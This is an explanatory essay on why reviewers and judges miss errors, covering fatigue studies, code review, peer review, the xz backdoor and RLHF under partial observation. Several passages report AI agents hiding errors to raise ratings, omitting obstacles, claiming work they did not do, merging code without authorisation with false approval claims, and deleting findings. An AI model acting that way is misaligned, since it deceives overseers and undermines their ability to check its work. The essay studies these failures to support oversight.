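Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control and decision-making use up a limited mental resource. Glöckner reports that 23 laboratories jointly tested the theory on 2,142 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. An effect that small could not explain even the weaker parole result. But laboratory tasks are shorter and less demanding than a day of hearings, so they cannot rule out fatigue at work.

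In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) looked for decision fatigue in nurses who rate how urgently callers to a Swedish telephone service need care. Calls went to nurses more or less at random, and shifts overlapped, so the researchers could compare nurses who had worked all morning with others who had just started. They also compared ratings before and after breaks.

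The researchers had registered two predictions in advance: tired nurses would fall back on their own most common rating, and they would rate cases as more urgent. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. The results do not rule out weaker or more specific effects, and the study measured changes in ratings, not mistakes. But most earlier field studies looked for patterns after the fact, which makes it easy to interpret almost any trend over a working day as fatigue. The parole study is still influential, and a 2026 paper, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, cites it as evidence without mentioning the objections.

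### Fatigue among data annotators

Some projects that pay people to label data now limit their workload. The annotators for *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 Bangla memes, worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. They labeled at most about 40 to 50 memes a day, because they had reported in a trial phase that their attention faded beyond that number. The daily limit is based on these reports rather than on a measured rise in errors. In *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), the median working time per labeler ranged from 32 to 125 minutes across sessions, but the sessions differed in too many ways to show what length is best.

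In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) analyzed the work of three students who labeled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students marked each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, or used one of two further labels for unclear cases. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of them also gave the same label in increasingly long runs, and the researchers interpreted this as a sign that they were labeling with little thought.

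The best predictor of agreement was how far apart in time the students had labeled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Speed did not explain the decline in agreement, because the students became much faster early on, while agreement stayed high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. Later batches took longer and coincided with tests and deadlines, so the students may have been tired or distracted by other work.

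The labelers may also have inflated the early agreement by comparing answers. The software hid their labels from one another, but three people who label the same tweets within a minute of each other may be sitting together. If they did compare answers, part of the later decline in agreement would come from their stopping, not from a loss of care. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because inattentive labelers can all choose "neutral" and an ambiguous tweet can divide even attentive ones.

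## Pressure, collusion and withheld evidence: influence on the reviewer's situation

A producer can influence a reviewer through the text of an answer, using flattery or a confident tone, or by changing the circumstances in which she judges it. The programmer who wrote the faulty leap-year function could show his reviewer only the years for which its output was right. He could get a friend to review it, or send forty other changes along with it. He could remind the reviewer that the whole team is waiting for her, or tell her that a senior engineer has already approved the code.

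These are five separate points of attack. A machine check lacks some of the weaknesses they rely on, but it has others.

| Point of attack | Weakness of a human judge | Machine check |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence the judge sees | She has to guess about whatever she cannot see | Demands the same evidence every time, but examines only what its rules cover |
| Choice of judge | A friend of the producer may accept anything | Returns the same verdict whoever runs it, though somebody chooses the tests |
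| Amount of work at once | She has less time for each answer and may approve by habit | Is as thorough the thousandth time as the first, unless somebody drops slow tests |
| What the judge gains or risks | She may approve to avoid trouble or earn a favour | Has no stake, but people who do can loosen it or switch it off |
| Apparent speaker | She may trust a name or a claim that others have approved | Ignores reputation, but a check of digital signatures accepts a stolen key |

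A coding task in *why do models task game* has a typical gap in its rules. An AI agent must make a dashboard's charts appear in under 150 milliseconds without spoiling how they look. A script can check both requirements, but the project's automatic pipeline checks neither, so the agent can mark unfinished work as ready for review. A reviewer who relies on the pipeline will miss the problem unless they ask for the script's output.

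### When failure looks like success

If correct and wrong work look identical to a judge, she must accept both at the same rate (t = f), so her approval gives no information about whether the work is correct. Extra time, rest and expertise don't help, because the material in front of her lacks the evidence she needs.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does when judges see only part of the work. In their main example, an AI agent installs software on a user's computer, and the judge sees only a log of messages, from which the agent can suppress errors. If the log contains nothing about a package, the agent may never have tried to install it, or may have tried, failed and hidden the error. The judge rates the log by the average value of these possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

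In a made-up example, the installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10 to the user and always appears in the log. A failure is worth −2 if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, since the user then doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Leaving the package alone is worth 0. When the log shows neither a success nor an error, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so she rates this case at 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 0 = −0.8.

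| Agent's habit | Success, true value and judge's rating | Failure, true value | Failure, judge's rating | Average true value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shows errors | 10 | −2 | −2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Hides errors | 10 | −4 | −0.8 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Hiding errors makes the agent less useful but raises its rating, so training on the ratings favours hiding them. If the judge compares the two failed installations directly, the usual RLHF preference formula predicts that she picks the log with the hidden error 77% of the time. If she could see everything, she would pick the log with the visible error 88% of the time.

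The outcome depends on how suspicious the judge is. If she assigns a probability p_hide to a hidden failure, silence gets a rating of −4 × p_hide, which is higher than the −2 for a visible error whenever p_hide is below 50%. Lang and colleagues varied the judge's suspicion and the penalty for hiding errors in simulations with their own numbers, and the agent switched to open logging exactly where their theory predicted.

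If an agent always tries the installation and always hides errors, a silent log means the installation failed, and a judge who knew the agent's habits would not be fooled. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the agent behaves would rate it correctly on average, but they consider such a judge unrealistic. Training also keeps changing the agent, so what a judge learned from earlier logs may no longer hold.

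### Why suspicion is not a complete remedy

Lang and colleagues call this result deceptive inflation. The judge rates the trained agent higher than the best possible agent, and also overestimates it by more. The definition does not refer to the agent's intentions.

A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem, which the paper calls overjustification. In its second example, a successful installation leaves no message by default, but the agent can switch on a long log that the judge would rather not read. If a success is worth 10 points and the long log takes away 1, the agent does better with the long log whenever the judge believes there is less than a 90% chance that silence means success. The paper compares this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

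At least one of the two problems has to appear whenever training on ratings leads away from the best agent. For any agent,

average rating − average true value = average overestimation − average underestimation.

The best agent has the highest true value, and the agent that RLHF favours has the highest rating. If neither agent is also top on the other measure, the favoured agent has a higher rating and a lower true value than the best agent, so its rating minus its true value is larger. The judge must then overestimate the favoured agent's work more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less even though the work is worse, which is overjustification. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and that the same events always leave the same evidence.

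No single attitude to silence is right in both examples, because trusting it rewards hidden errors in the first and distrusting it rewards clutter in the second. Distrust can also backfire in the first example. When the simulated judge was 90% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure, the agent attempted an installation that it would have been better off skipping.

One possible remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of what the judge sees and believes. In four simulated tests, ordinary RLHF never found the best action, while the adjusted version found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. In the fourth, no number of comparisons could reveal how much the judge would mind the agent suppressing errors, because a successful installation looks the same to her either way. The method also requires knowing the judge's beliefs, and nobody knows a real person's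 beliefs exactly. The analysis assumes idealised judges who weigh the possibilities consistently and always know what they want. Lang and colleagues expect real judges to do at least as badly.

### Reports that leave out obstacles

Someone who hands a task to an AI agent and then reads its report is in a similar position to the judge with the log. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) compares such agents to employees who hide problems from a superior to protect their image, or who pass on only good news.

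OpenAI found a version of this in its own models in November 2026. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. On most other alignment tests they scored about the same as that model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which summarizes OpenAI's findings, says that the models knew about these obstacles, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Such omissions can be hard to spot. If an agent adding up a year's expenses from monthly files cannot find the one for March and doesn't say so, a reviewer cannot tell from the total that it covers only eleven months.

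The result fits the account by Lang and colleagues, but it does not establish that judges caused the omissions by rewarding clean reports. Adding instructions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, which suggests that the models were able to report the obstacles.

A larger test measured how much a reader can infer from a report that mentions no problems. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text, then compared their final reports with records of what they had done. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never opened some of the assigned files. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

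About 53% of all runs were therefore incomplete with no gap reported, and about 33% were complete. If the complete runs reported no gaps, roughly 62% of the reports that listed no gaps came from an incomplete review. This real-world counterpart of p_hide is far above the 20% in the worked example. A reader who assumed that a clean report meant a complete review would be wrong more often than right. Runs that overclaimed also missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that opened every file.

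A program could catch these gaps without relying on the report by comparing the assigned files with the files the agent opened. But it would miss cases where the agent opened a file without examining it properly.

Models may also leave things out for reasons unrelated to approval. In *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave models the role of a research agent that had verified a potentially dangerous result, such as a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption. The agent could send only one report, and the instructions mentioned that reports often leak to the military. GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports, and in 57% of episodes it also deleted the result. The other three models rarely deleted the finding, and always said so when they did. Some people would approve of GPT-5.6's choice, but the organisation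 receiving the report could not have told from it that anything was missing.

### Pressure to approve

A judge who sees all the evidence may still have something to lose by rejecting an answer. Suppose a reviewer loses 9 units, in blame and repairs, if she approves wrong work, and 1 unit if she holds up correct work. If q is the probability that the work is correct, her expected loss is 9(1 − q) from approving it and q from rejecting it, so she should approve when q is above 90%. If angry colleagues raise her loss from holding up correct work to 3 units, the threshold falls to 75%. This pressure doesn't change how well she can tell correct work from wrong work, but it leads her to accept more of both.

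A well-known example of such pressure involved xz Utils, a free data-compression package included in most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes in 2021. In 2022 other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed for a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Tan later became a co-maintainer, with the power to approve changes and publish releases.

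Two versions released in early 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker run commands on affected machines. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024 after noticing that remote logins took about half a second too long. Many who have studied the case suspect the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, because they left almost no other trace online, but nobody has proved it.

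The operation relied on a single overworked person who had good reason to want help and could not check who was asking. By the time the backdoor appeared, the producer of the code had become one of its judges. The operation also withheld evidence, since some of the malicious code was in the packaged releases but not in the public repository, where other developers would normally look at changes.

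Guilt about a slow reply can't be used to pressure an automated check, but people decide what such checks do, and Tan had some influence there too. In 2023 Tan got a change accepted into a Google service that automatically tests open-source software. The change altered how the service tested xz and may have made the backdoor harder to find.

### Reviewers who choose each other's papers

Large computer science conferences receive thousands of papers and cannot assign reviewers entirely by hand. Many ask reviewers which papers they would like to read and feed the answers into matching software. This helps experts get papers they understand, but it also lets a producer influence who judges their work.

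In *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, described how a group of authors exploited a conference's reliance on reviewers to disclose their own conflicts of interest. They secretly told each other which papers were theirs, asked to review them without declaring the connection, and gave them high scores. Each member had something to gain, because publications at these conferences matter for jobs and promotions.

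One dishonest reviewer can undo the benefit of a panel. Suppose three independent reviewers each accept 80% of sound papers and 30% of flawed ones, and the majority decides. Together they accept about 90% of sound papers and 22% of flawed ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 4.1. If one of them is a colluder who always votes to accept, the panel accepts 96% of sound papers and 51% of flawed ones, and the factor falls to 1.9, which is worse than the 2.7 for a single honest reviewer. Two colluders form a majority, so the panel accepts every paper.

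A fixed program cannot return a favour the way a human reviewer can. The nearest equivalent would be letting an author choose which tests his own program must pass.

### Votes and approvals from unknown sources

Public rankings of AI models let almost anyone be a judge. Chatbot Arena, for example, hides the names of the two competing models until a visitor has voted. This is supposed to stop people from voting for a favourite, but it fails if voters can recognise a model by its answers.

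Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested this weakness in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They could identify the model behind an answer with more than 95% accuracy, and in an offline simulation of the site, about a thousand coordinated votes were enough to alter the ranking. They worked with the site's developers on defences. The experiment shows that the site's ranking was vulnerable, but it is not evidence that anyone had actually manipulated it this way.

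Coordinated voting does much more damage than careless voting. If two equally good models have split 10,000 votes evenly, another thousand visitors who click at random will leave the split close to even, but a thousand who all support the same model will give it 54.5% of the total. It is hard for the site to work out from a stream of votes how many separate people cast them. Votes cannot change the result of a test with fixed answers, although a producer who gets the answers in advance can train on them.

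*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes coding agents in real use that merged changes into a project's main code without authorisation and falsely claimed that review agents had approved them. A person who reads such a claim may see no reason to repeat the review. A program that looks up approvals in the project's records would not rely on the claim, but an agent that could write to those records could forge an approval.

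## Code review

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the project's main code. A reviewer sees the diff (the lines added and removed), the author's description of the change and the results of automatic checks. She can approve the change, request corrections or just comment.

By the time a reviewer looks at a change, a program has usually built the software and run the project's tests. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of the projects examined on the code-hosting site GitHub had set up such checks. A pass means that the code builds and handles the cases somebody thought to test. The reviewer still has to decide whether the change does what people asked for and whether others will be able to maintain it. *Deep Learning-based Code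 Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) uses a classification of review comments by Mäntylä and Lassenius, who found that 77% of the problems reviewers raised concerned how easy the code was to understand and change, and 23% concerned what it did.

Code review used to be more formal. In the 1970s, Michael Fagan of IBM had small teams inspect code in meetings, with a trained moderator and a checklist. As Kamalı and colleagues recount, he reported that these inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing. Later research found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, which helped make the meetings seem unnecessary. Today one or two colleagues usually read the diff in their own time.

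### Planted security flaws

Researchers plant flaws in code to find out what reviewers miss (attackers plant flaws too, as in the xz case). Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to review, without mentioning security (*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, 2021). Most were software developers, and 105 had at least three years of professional experience.

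Both versions of the change failed to check user input. One inserted the user's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could enter text that changed the query. This attack, called SQL injection, appears in textbooks. The other accepted any whole number, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. The second flaw is no harder to fix, but it doesn't resemble a famous attack, and reviewers found it much less often.

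After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed the flaw now found it, so they knew enough to find it but had not been looking for that sort of problem. The second look also gave them more time, which may explain some of the improvement. Even then, 60 of the 146 (41%) never found it.

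Other studies from before AI agents had similar results. According to Braz and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) found that people who reviewed web applications specifically for security were still relatively ineffective at finding SQL injection flaws. Reviewers seldom mention security in ordinary reviews, and only about 1% of review comments on the Chromium browser project concerned possible security flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), a follow-up by Braz and others, found that telling reviewers to consider security also helped them detect vulnerabilities.

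### Silent defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people who check code that an AI agent has written for them. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, knew at least basic Python. Each completed two rounds of three short tasks, and an agent wrote one function for each task. In every round, one function was correct, one had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a silent defect that the checks missed.

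Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had to get the checks to pass before moving on, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, so their false acceptance rate was 61%. The paper does not report how often they wrongly rejected or spoiled correct code, which leaves their true acceptance rate unknown.

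| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend a second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Keeps a person's first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
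| Merge duplicate tags | Treats capitals as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The tasks differed so much that the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants' confidence hardly varied, so it was almost no guide to whether the code was right. In 34 of the 43 cases they failed (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

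Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 for resolved defects and 3.49 for the others. They also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect after finding it, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. On the tasks where they resolved the defect, they spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

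In 65 of the 71 failures, participants did something beyond running the supplied checks. But in 23 of those, they did only something generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own work. Such checks aren't enough to find the refund defect, for example, because someone has to think of entering a charge and an equal refund and then notice that the total isn't zero.

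Those 29 cases are about two-thirds of the 43 failures. In five more, participants tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. In another five, they produced output that exposed the defect but did not realise what it meant, and in the last four they recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it.

Programmers who rated their skill higher resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

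Participants also resolved more of the silent defects in the second round (51%, up from 28%), though their confidence barely changed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better and recognised more of the defects the checks exposed. They may have learned what to look for from seeing their earlier results, or from practice.

### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected people to check more carefully after seeing the agent fail, but overall they found no such effect. Participants caught 39% of silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. This comparison is weak because participants met the tasks in the same order in both rounds. Half of the "before" cases were in the second round, after participants had already seen the agent fail in the first.

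Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came directly after the visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came between the two. The correct task may have been enough to restore their trust in the agent.

The second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.046) and remained so after adjusting for task difficulty, but a few different outcomes would have changed the result. The published figures are also inconsistent, since 40% of 35 cases is 14 and the two groups contain only 13 successes. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%. The researchers call the result suggestive.

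The study also differs from ordinary code review because participants were accepting short functions they had requested themselves, not reviewing a colleague's change to a large program. One participant said they would have checked more if the result had mattered, but the tasks felt low-stakes.

### More code and fewer explanations

AI agents now open pull requests themselves. OpenAI's Codex opened more than 400,000 on GitHub within two months of its release, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). To learn how programmers think this affects reviewers, the researchers used a language model to sort through 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, then worked out by hand how the causes and effects described there were connected.

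Discussions of code review most often start with the volume of code. One developer using agents can produce many times more code than before, but a team can review more only by adding reviewers or spending less time on each change. Many writers report that reviewers skim, tire of reviewing, and lose the motivation to do it well.

A second complaint is that AI-written code looks professional whether or not it works. One writer described senior engineers "rubber-stamping code that looks idiomatic but hides subtle bugs". Clumsy code used to be a rough sign of a careless author, but reviewers can no longer rely on that sign.

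The third complaint is that design intent gets lost. Suppose a colleague wrote the leap-year function that returns true for every year divisible by four. The reviewer can ask why, and the colleague may answer that the program handles only dates between 1950 and 2050, for which the simple rule is correct. If an agent wrote the function and nobody considered the range of dates, the reviewer has to work out from the code what it was meant to do, which leaves her no independent standard to judge it by.

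All of this is opinion. Agarwal and colleagues treat their sources as arguments rather than records of what happened, and note that some were written to sell something and others may have been written by AI. They offer their theory as a set of possible causes for other researchers to test.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. The survey gives a more direct view of what reviewers want, though it too records only what people say they do. Respondents wanted a pull request to have a clear purpose, a limited scope, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. Without these, the reviewer has to do work that the author skipped, and respondents were more likely to postpone or reject the request. They did not reject pull requests simply because AI had written them.

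Project records provide some evidence that AI-written code takes more work to review. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Some projects have responded with rules. Another study cited by Rahman and colleagues found that 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects had a policy on AI contributions, and about half of those policies required contributors to disclose AI use.

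### Do reviewers become less careful?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. The share of reviews that were approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines in their latest reviews than in their earliest. The researchers think habituation is the most likely explanation.

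But the share of approvals would also rise if the agents' code improved. All the agents received updates during the seven months, and the study did not measure code quality. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has less to write about.

In the same projects, approvals of agents' pull requests rose while approvals of human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. The difference is consistent with growing trust in agents, whether or not they had earned it. The median time from opening a request to its review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which the researchers attribute to longer queues.

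Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend in their own GitHub data. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. Both findings can be true, since people may review more of the agents' changes while looking at each one less closely.

In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

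### How well review agents find bugs

If people cannot keep up, a team may let AI agents review the code as well. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects to test how well that works. Each task is based on a pull request that contained a bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the merge, and people discovered and fixed the other half later. The agent gets the code as it was at the time and writes a list of comments, and three LLM judges decide whether any comment identifies the known bug.

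In its first five comments, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs, and each review cost about $3. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7% of all the bugs. The tests ended in July 2026, so they do not cover the newest models.

These percentages measure only the share of known bugs that an agent finds. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the benchmark does not check whether comments that match no known bug were correct. The results are therefore evidence about the false acceptance rate, but not about the true acceptance rate.

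Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the diff, and both problems matter in big companies. On 800 further tasks from one company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs in those tasks were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks, and this difference explains about a fifth of the drop.

Agents using the leading models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only about 8% of them. In one task from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Whoever writes the code usually writes both, so they could exploit this error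 deliberately.

Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems but worse at catching severe bugs. Yang and colleagues calculate that a person and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone.

The researchers put equal numbers of bugs that people had caught and missed in the benchmark, so the 50% is not a measured success rate. The combined figure adds the agent's 64.2% success on the missed half to the half that people had caught. It assumes that people would still catch the same bugs after the agent arrived.

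### Starting from an AI review

The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that assumption. They planted 48 problems in 12 small programs, and 29 developers (all but one of them working professionals) carried out 72 reviews. In a third of the reviews, developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review written by ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

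| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems in the starting review, average | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted problems in the final review, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Problems of any kind reported, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time, minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
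| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept 89% of ChatGPT's points on average, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, and found hardly any planted problems that it had missed. If ChatGPT finds 42% of the problems, a developer working alone finds 50%, and the two overlap only by chance, together they should find 1 − 0.58 × 0.5, or 71%. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review found 50%, no more than those who had no help. The true overlap is probably larger than chance, because some problems are easy for everyone, but the developers seem to have replaced part of their own search with ChatGPT's. This resembles the omission errors of automation bias.

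The longer reviews contained more minor points but not a greater number of serious ones. Two other developers rated the severity of each problem from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, and ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT missed that a conversion to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16. Even complete AI reviews did not save time, since developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

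The experiment is too small to rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost zero, but the margin of error runs from about halving the odds to about doubling them. Most of the planted problems concerned maintainability, so the study included relatively few outright bugs. Today's review agents also find far more problems than GPT-4 did, and a developer who adopts all of a better agent's comments will miss less.

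A person still has to look beyond an AI review agent's comments to find the problems it misses. Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers finish their own inspection before reading the AI's review, but did not test this order.

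## Peer review of scientific papers

Unlike code reviewers, who usually know whether a change passes its tests before they read it, referees of scientific papers rarely have a comparable check. A journal or conference sends each submission to a few researchers in the field, who write reports and recommend accepting or rejecting it. A journal editor or conference area chair then decides. Most referees are unpaid and fit the work around their own research.

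### What referees can check

A referee's verdict of "accept" combines judgments on much more than correctness. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, drew ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines and assessed how well referees can judge each one before the decision. They found that referees can judge only completeness of reporting fairly reliably, because gaps are visible in the manuscript. Referees have partial evidence for correctness, methods, coverage of earlier work, reproducibility and ethics, but no reliable standard at that point for novelty, importance, clarity and fit with the venue.

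Referees also leave some of the available evidence unread. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 74% of which came with source code. One participating scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had read the code, and admitted to not doing so regularly because it would take too long. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* describes a trial at the medical journal *BMJ* in which referees spent an average of just under two hours on a paper.

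Some review forms explicitly allow referees to assess a paper without checking its details carefully. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, referees in 2021 rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 meant that the referee was "fairly confident" but had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only a 5 meant that they had.

If an author invents data and describes them plausibly, a referee who sees only the description can't detect the invention unless it leaves traces in the text. A judge reading an installation log with the errors removed is in a similar position.

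### Errors planted in manuscripts

Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses with its authors' permission, and sent it to 420 referees. Their trial appears in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997) and was published in full in 1998. The 221 referees who replied commented on a median of two of the eight weaknesses, and none commented on more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a significant difference. One group of referees did not know they were in a study and did about as well as the others.

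Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* referees. Each referee was sent three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors.

The error referees found most often was biased randomisation, meaning that patients were not properly assigned to treatments at random. More than 60% of the referees who recommended rejection identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Referees who missed the error were therefore less likely to recommend rejection, but some apparently noticed it and still did not recommend rejecting the paper.

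A panel is more likely to find an error than one referee. If three referees work independently and each has a 30% chance of finding an error, all three miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). But some errors are harder to find than others. If only 10% of referees would notice an error, all three miss it 73% of the time (0.9³).

These trials may understate how well referees can find errors, because a referee who has found three serious errors has little reason to look for six more. They may also overstate it, because few real submissions contain nine major errors, and errors are easier to miss when they are rare.

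Training reviewers has helped only a little. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, found one trial that measured error detection, with 418 reviewers. Trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors, compared with 2.7 for untrained ones (a difference of 0.55, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). According to a summary of the *BMJ* training trial on a site run by the non-profit ASAPbio, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

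Trained referees were also more likely to recommend rejection. They may have become better at recognising errors, or just more willing to object. Every test paper contained errors, so the trial cannot show whether training would have led them to reject sound papers more often.

### The same paper before two committees

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees to see how often the committees agreed. Cortes and Lawrence organised the 2014 experiment and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In the repeat, the committees did not know that anyone else was judging the same papers.

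| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither (including withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Split decisions expected from random choice | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The figures for random choice come from the formula 2a(1 − a), which is the share of papers two committees disagree on if each accepts a fraction a of them at random. The real committees agreed more often than that, but another committee would still have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Their choices for oral presentations and spotlights, the most prestigious categories, were close to random. One committee picked 29 papers for these categories and the other picked 25, and they agreed on three.

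Cortes and Lawrence offer an explanation based on the 2014 scores. They treat each score as a sum:

score = quality on which referees agree + the referee's general leniency + the referee's own opinion of this paper.

The estimated variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correction for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other referees did not share.

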